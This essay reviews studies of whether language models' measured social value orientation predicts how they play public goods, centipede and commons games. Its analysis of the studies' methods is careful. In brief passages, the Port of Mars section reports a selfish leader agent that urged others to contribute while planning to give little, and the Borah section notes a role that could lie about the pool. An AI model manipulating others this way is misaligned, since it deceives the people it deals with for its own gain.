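- The model can act out a weight that someone assigns to it in a prompt.
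- The score forecasts what the model will do in deployment, when it works for real users.

We need separate evidence that a model can act out an assigned weight on others' payoffs, that it has a stable weight of its own, and that this weight predicts its conduct. A model that acts out an assigned weight may have no stable weight of its own, just as an actor can play a miser convincingly without being one. Even a stable weight would be a poor predictor of the model's conduct in a job where most decisions depend on something else, such as guessing what the other side will do.

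### One utility function for tasks and games

Abels and colleagues tested the first claim most directly. They gave three open models of about 30 billion parameters (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) their battery of 15 choice tasks and three games, and fitted the same utility function to both. Six of the tasks, including the slider, divide money between the model and a passive recipient. The other nine set money against an environmental benefit. Up to a constant, the utility function is

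U = m × [(1 − a) × own + a × other] − e × |own − other| + g × environmental outcome.

Here m, e and g are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and a is the altruism share, the fraction of m placed on the other player's payoff. If e is zero, w is a/(1 − a), so w is 1 when a is 0.5 and 0 when a is 0. Because a can't be negative, a model that put negative weight on the other player's payoff would mostly look selfish.

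The model plays each game for one to five rounds with a scripted partner, and the prompt includes the partner's rule. Each round, both players get 10 new tokens and choose a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, each token a player contributes pays something back to that player and something to the partner.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls short of a threshold.
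- In the common-pool game, both draw on a shared stock that regrows unless they deplete it.

The public goods game clearly separates selfish from generous agents. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.7 to the model and 0.8 to the partner. The model loses 0.3 by contributing it and the partner gains 0.8, so a linear agent contributes if its weight w is above 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. In the scenarios where a token is worth the same to both players, this threshold ranges from 0.03 to 0.90. Setting the environment aside, an agent contributes everything in all of these scenarios if its weight is 1, and nothing if its weight is 0.

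When the models had no instructions about what to value, all three had an altruism share of about 0.5 in the tasks, which means a weight near 1 on others' payoffs. In every game, the share was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also much lower in the games, while the weight on equality was close to zero in both settings.

The partners still earned a fair amount in the collective-risk and common-pool games, but selfish play can explain that. Suppose the players are 3 tokens short of the threshold, and missing it means a 90% chance of losing three-quarters of what they kept. A player who contributes nothing can expect to keep 3.25 of their 10 tokens, while one who contributes the missing 3 keeps 7. A selfish player would therefore contribute, which also protects the partner.

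### Why the last round matters

A generous model could look selfish in a long game because it plans badly. For example, if its partner copies its previous move, contributing now leads the partner to contribute next round, but a short-sighted model would fail to account for this.

Abels and colleagues therefore used the weights they had estimated from the tasks to predict only the final round of each game. The final choice has no later consequences, so foresight is irrelevant. The partner's rule can depend on earlier moves but not on the current one, and the model has the rule, so it can determine the partner's move. This makes the choice an ordinary division of payoffs, as in a decomposed game.

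The gap remained for every model in every game, with each model's choices earning it more than the task-based weights predicted. The gap was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where the weights predicted a fairly even split but the models kept most of the money. Poor planning may widen the gap in earlier rounds, but it can't be the whole cause.

The test doesn't rule out simpler errors, such as miscalculating what a contribution pays, which is harder to work out from a formula than from a list of payoff pairs. Abels and colleagues also had no human participants. People with prosocial scores often defect too, so some gap between score and conduct may be normal, although a fall from about 1 to about 0 is very large.

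### What else could explain the gap

The models may recognise the tasks from their training data and know that many people share in them. Public goods games are at least as well known, and the textbook solution for a self-interested player is to contribute nothing. Recognition could therefore explain both the sharing in the tasks and the low contributions in the games, with the models giving a familiar answer in each.

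Wording is another possible explanation. The recipient in a task is passive, while the partner in a game also has tokens to play, and a model may treat a game as something to win. But the prompts described the choice as a community contribution, which should encourage generosity if it has any effect. Each game had only one wording, so the experiment can't measure how much wording matters.

A researcher could test whether the format affects a model's choice by presenting the same payoffs as a slider item and as a contribution game. Suppose that each player starts with 10 tokens, and each token contributed returns 0.7 to the contributor and 0.8 to the other player. If the partner contributes 5 tokens and the model contributes nothing, the model gets 14 and the partner gets 8.5. If the model contributes all 10, it gets 11 and the partner gets 16.5. The slider item would be a line from (14, 8.5)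 to (11, 16.5). If the model picks (11, 16.5) on the slider but contributes nothing in the game, the format is responsible, because the payoffs are identical.

The games also make several goals compete within one choice, whereas most of the tasks involve only one or two at a time. A model might simplify a complicated choice by considering only its own payoff. Competition between the partner and the environment can't fully explain the change in weights, because both lost weight in the games while the model's own payoff gained weight.

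Finally, the utility function could be wrong. Its equality term allows the weight to be higher when the model is ahead than when it is behind, a common complication, but the fits showed little sign of this. The function has no term for reciprocity. However, the scripts include both generous and ungenerous partners, so a model that is generous only to generous partners would probably get a share between 0 and 0.5. Reciprocity alone is therefore unlikely to produce a share near zero.

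The paper specifies low reasoning effort for the tasks but gives no setting for the games. If the models reasoned for longer in the games, that could explain part of the gap.

### What instructed personas change

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 personas, written descriptions of what to value. One persona cares only about its own material outcome, another only about other people's, and another about both equally. Some also care about equality, inequality or the environment.

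With these instructions, most of the gap in altruism disappeared:

| Altruism share the persona should have | Average in tasks | Average in games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Personas at the extremes are the easiest cases, because they state outright that one side's payoff doesn't matter. Agreement there doesn't show that a model could distinguish a share of 0.4 from one of 0.5. In the games, the models hardly separated nearby values of the weight on money as a whole. Personas that should have had weights of 0.33 and 0.50 averaged 0.47 and 0.48.

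Some instructions also carried over badly. A persona that cared only about the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1. Its average was 0.99 in the collective-risk game but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

The personas made it possible to compare how well the tasks and the other games predict a model's weights in a given game. The other games were clearly better for the weights on money and the environment, where estimates from two games generally agreed more closely than estimates from a game and the tasks. For altruism, the tasks did about as well as the other games. With Gemma and Qwen, the instructions, the tasks and the other games all tracked altruism closely. Muse's altruism in the public goods game was closer to its altruism in the tasks than to its altruism in the other two games.

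Abels and colleagues used the model fitted to one game, without adjusting it, to predict individual choices in another. Its predictions were usually at least as accurate as those based on the persona's intended weights and an assumption of perfect play. Models fitted to the collective-risk game predicted best, perhaps because that game combines a personal cost, as in the public goods game, with a shared loss that players can prevent, as in the common-pool game. This comparison doesn't include predictions from the tasks, so the evidence that games work better than tasks comes from the agreement between estimates.

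Persona instructions create the agreement between a model's choices in the tasks and its choices in the games. Without them, the same three models looked generous in the tasks and selfish in the games, so results obtained with personas are little help in predicting how an uninstructed model will treat a partner.

### A model's own score and the centipede game

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara and colleagues compared the slider scores of their eight models with how the models played a centipede game. In this game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking 75% of a pot, which leaves 25% for the other player. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn.

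Passing is risky because the other player may take the pot on the next turn. The table shows the minimum weight a linear agent must place on the other player's payoff for passing to be worthwhile when it expects the other player to do so.

| Turn | Take now: self, other | Pass, and the other takes: self, other | Pass if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 10 | 20, 60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 60, 20 | 30, 90 | 0.43 |
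| 3 | 90, 30 | 40, 120 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 120, 40 | 50, 150 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 150, 50 | 60, 180 | 0.69 |

Even a selfish player who expects the other to pass would pass, to take a bigger pot two turns later. A slider score therefore can't determine how an agent plays most of this game.

The sixth and last turn is an exception because nobody moves after it, which makes it a decomposed game in the strict sense. In the "fair-end" version, the player can take 180 and leave 60, or pass and give both players 140. A linear agent passes if w is above 40/80, or 0.5. In the "zero-end" version, passing leaves both players with nothing, so a linear agent would pass only if w were below −3.

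The models' default play varied a lot. GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took the pot at nearly every turn. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end version. GPT-5.4, a later release of the same model, took the pot every time from the third turn on. Most models played almost the same way with both endings.

Saponara and colleagues found no link between the average slider score and how long the game lasted, but they plotted only eight models, which could easily miss a real link. With that few models, a correlation has to be about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and the average correlation between SVO and cooperation in people is only about 0.3. The slider scores also shifted with the prompt and the order of the options, which would weaken any measured link. The result doesn't support the claim that a model's own score predicts its play, but it is only weak evidence against that claim.

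### Prompts that carry human profiles

In the second part of the experiment, the researchers used SVO conditioning, based on 56 patterns of slider answers from people who had played the same centipede games (164 in the zero-end version and 162 in the fair-end version). Each prompt listed the six items with one person's choices, the resulting angle and the type label, and included an instruction that the model must act accordingly. The researchers then averaged the model's play over the 56 patterns, giving more weight to those that were more common among people.

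This brought the models closer to the human data. The error is the average distance between a model's probability of taking the pot and the human probability.

| Version | Average error by default | Average error with profiles | Average reduction per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-end | 0.32 | 0.24 | 25% |
| Fair-end | 0.46 | 0.28 | 36% |

The remaining errors are large. In the zero-end version, only two of the eight conditioned models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini, come closer to the human data than a player who tosses a coin at every turn. In the fair-end version, five of the eight do.

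Averaging could also produce part of the improvement. If a model always takes the pot by default, and the profiles make it pass arbitrarily half of the time, its average rate of taking falls from 1 to 0.5, which is closer to the human data at most turns. The error would stay the same if a model got the profiles backwards, as long as the overall average didn't change.

A better test is whether the prosocial profiles make a model pass more. Saponara and colleagues fitted a curve for each turn that relates the assigned angle to the probability of taking, using the data from all eight models. Their published coefficients imply these probabilities for two common human scores:

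| Turn | Zero-end, 8° | Zero-end, 37° | Fair-end, 8° | Fair-end, 37° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

The higher angle lowers the probability of taking at every turn except the last turn of the zero-end version, where passing would hurt both players. This is good evidence that the models connect the profile to the game sensibly, and can therefore act out an assigned orientation.

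The connection between score and conduct is loose, though. On the last turn of the fair-end version, a linear agent that scores 8 degrees has a weight below 0.41 and should always take, but the models took only 54% of the time. The prompt also supplies the answers, the angle and the label together, so the experiment can't show which of them the models used. GPT-5.4-Mini had the best fit in the fair-end version but passed the test on the rules less than 23% of the time, so a model can evidently match the average of human play without understanding the game very well.

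The human data would allow a stricter test because the same people completed the slider measure and played the game. Researchers could check whether a model given one person's profile predicts that person's moves better than a model given someone else's profile does.

### Assigned orientations in groups

Other researchers have assigned agents an angle instead of measuring it, and had them interact in groups. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) uses a game called Port of Mars, in which five settlers on Mars divide their time between earning points and maintaining shared infrastructure. Everyone loses if the infrastructure fails. Each player was a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, given a description of SVO and an angle of −15, 0, 15, 30 or 60 degrees.

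The agents' behavior roughly matched their angles. The player at −15 degrees spent about 3 blocks of time per round on the infrastructure and finished with 10 points on average, while the player at 60 degrees spent about 7 and finished with 4. When they could gain points by damaging the infrastructure, the player at −15 degrees did so 60% of the time and the player at 60 degrees did so 20% of the time.

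An agent's conduct can shift in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In a separate test that used four cultural outlooks instead of angles, the agents' spending on the infrastructure ranged from 13 to 34 depending on the outlook. People with the same outlooks averaged between 47.5 and 52.5, with no significant differences. The descriptions had created differences that weren't in the human data. Slumbers and colleagues had no human data on SVO in this game, so the agents at −15 and 60 degrees may also exaggerate how much people with those scores differ.

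Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, assigned orientations only to leaders. Groups of agents harvested a shared resource over six cycles. In some groups the agents elected a leader, and in others one leader stayed in place throughout. With eight copies of GPT-4o that had instructions to be truthful, groups with a permanent leader had these results:

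| Leader's type | Leader's harvest per cycle | Groups that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 3.0 | 80% |
| Prosocial | 4.9 | 90% |
| Individualistic | 9.1 | 40% |
| Competitive | 34.7 | 0% |

With a full stock and average regrowth, each agent could harvest 6.25 without shrinking the resource. The types again behaved as their orientations would suggest, but the amounts they harvested depended on the setting. The competitive leader harvested 11.5 per cycle when it was one of four candidates for election, less than when it was the permanent leader. This is partly because groups with a permanent competitive leader usually collapsed in the first cycle, when there was most to take.

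The two studies found conflicting effects of selfish leaders on their groups. In Port of Mars, groups survived more often when the leader had a low angle. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that these leaders persuaded others to contribute while contributing little themselves. In one game, the leader at −15 degrees urged the others to put the port's health first while planning to contribute as little as possible. Every Port of Mars group contained the same five orientations, so appointing a selfish leader didn't add a selfish member. In Faulkner and colleagues' groups, appointing a selfish leader did add a selfish member, who could take a third of the resource in one cycle. An orientation may therefore predict an agent's own choices fairly well without predicting how its group will fare.

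Both studies also define the angle by the average payoff of all the other players, which changes what a weight means. An agent with a weight of 1 on the average of four others would give up only 0.25 points for one of them to gain a point. This makes no difference for shared infrastructure, because everyone benefits equally. But in a trade with one partner, an agent at 45 degrees would be much less generous than a person with a weight of 1 on that partner's payoff.

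### Angles that the slider cannot produce

Faulkner and colleagues draw each leader's angle at random from a range for its type. They take the borders between types from the slider, whose scores run from −16.26 to 61.39 degrees, but extend the competitive range down to −45 degrees and the altruistic range up to 90.

| Type | Range for drawing angles | Part that slider scores can reach | Share beyond the slider |
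|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 57.15° to 90° | 57.15° to 61.39° | 87% |
| Competitive | −45° to −12.04° | −16.26° to −12.04° | 87% |

An angle of 75 degrees makes sense only as a direction in the payoff plane, where it means a weight of 3.7. The study combines the ring's scale with the slider's borders, so it mislabels some agents. For example, a linear agent with a direction of 60 degrees has a weight of 1.73 and scores 52.91 on the slider, which is prosocial. The altruistic border in the payoff plane is at about 67 degrees. If the drawn angles are directions, 29% of the "altruists" would score as prosocial on the slider, and 34% of the "competitors" would score as individualists.

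Port of Mars has a milder form of the same problem. Its main angles all fall within the slider's range, although an additional set of experiments goes down to −30 degrees. But Slumbers and colleagues describe the angle as a point on a circle and then apply the slider's category boundaries. If the angles are read as directions, the players at −15 and 60 degrees would score as an individualist and a prosocial on the slider, not as a competitor and an altruist.

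How much this changes the agents' behaviour depends on whether the model responds to the number or to the words around it. Comparisons between high and low angles still hold, but the labels and any comparison with people who took the slider are unreliable. Researchers can avoid the problem by using the ring's borders for directions. Saponara and colleagues avoided it by using profiles from people's actual answers, which can't leave the slider's range.

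Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Interest*, changed the meaning of the angle altogether. Their ASVO agents live in simulated schools, workplaces and families, and each has eight desires, such as comfort, that rise and fall with events. After each step, an agent works out how satisfied it is, estimates how satisfied the others are, and computes

angle = arctan(others' satisfaction / own satisfaction).

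If the angle leaves the range for the agent's assigned type, the next prompt steers the agent back towards it.

This angle measures who is doing well, which can differ from what the agent wants. A selfish agent with contented neighbours gets a high angle, and a generous agent among miserable people gets a low one. The formula also adds a constant to keep both satisfactions positive, so the angle is always between 0 and 90 degrees and can't be negative, as a competitive agent's should be. Because the prompts keep correcting the agents, conduct that fits the assigned type shows that the corrections work but is little evidence of whether the orientation would last without them.

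### From a score to a forecast

An agent's position can matter as much as its orientation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) had four copies of a model draw money from a shared pool of $120 over 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining money doubled, up to the original $120. Taking $3 raised the taker's score by 0.25 points after the loss to the pool, and lowered each of the other three players' scores by 0.75. A linear agent with a weight above 0.11 on each other player's payoff would therefore take nothing.

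When all four players had equal power, five of the six models in the main results sustained the pool in every run. Players can do this without any concern for others, even though it looks cooperative. Llama-3.3-70B's groups earned 920 points in every run, exactly what four selfish players would earn by taking $60 a round, the most the pool can replace, and emptying it in the last round. Players who took nothing would have earned 1,440.

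Borah then made one player a "king", who moved last and could take everything left in the pool. GPT-5 had sustained the pool in every run when the players were equal, but with a king its pool collapsed in every run, after about four rounds on average. The king also loses future income when the pool collapses, so short-sightedness may explain the collapses as much as selfishness does.

People also labelled samples of the models' written reasoning as prosocial or individualistic. When GPT-4o played the king, 90% of its samples were labelled prosocial, but this fell to 50% when the king could also lie about the size of the pool. Each percentage is based on about ten samples. The labels describe what a model wrote in one role and are not measured scores.

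The studies that compare a model's measured score with how it plays cover few kinds of model. Abels and colleagues used three mid-sized open models. Saponara and colleagues included larger ones, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but with reasoning turned off. Neither study tested a Claude or Gemini model, or a large proprietary model with reasoning on, so the results may not apply to the agents that companies deploy.

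In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) had 225 agents choose where to live in a simulated city, where a move could help the mover and harm everyone else. The older reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini mostly served themselves, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the group even when this left them worse off. The experiment did not measure the agents' SVO, but models that differ this much would be good for testing whether an SVO score predicts the difference.

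Researchers need about 85 models, or versions of a model, to detect a correlation of 0.3 between score and conduct, and more if some versions differ only slightly. Testing one agent in detail is more practical. The researcher estimates the agent's weight on others' payoffs from choices it makes under its real system prompt, uses that weight to record predictions for new situations in which helping requires giving up different amounts, and then observes what the agent does. The predictions should at least be more accurate than those from a simple rule such as "always favour the user".

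In some jobs, an agent's weight on others' payoffs would hardly affect its conduct. When an agent negotiates a price, every dollar its user saves is a dollar the seller loses, so a linear agent with a weight of 0.9 bargains as hard as one with a weight of 0. The two behave differently only when the other side would gain more than the user loses. Suppose a later delivery date costs the user $20 and saves the seller $50. The user's agent agrees to it without compensation only if its weight on the seller's payoff is above 0.4.
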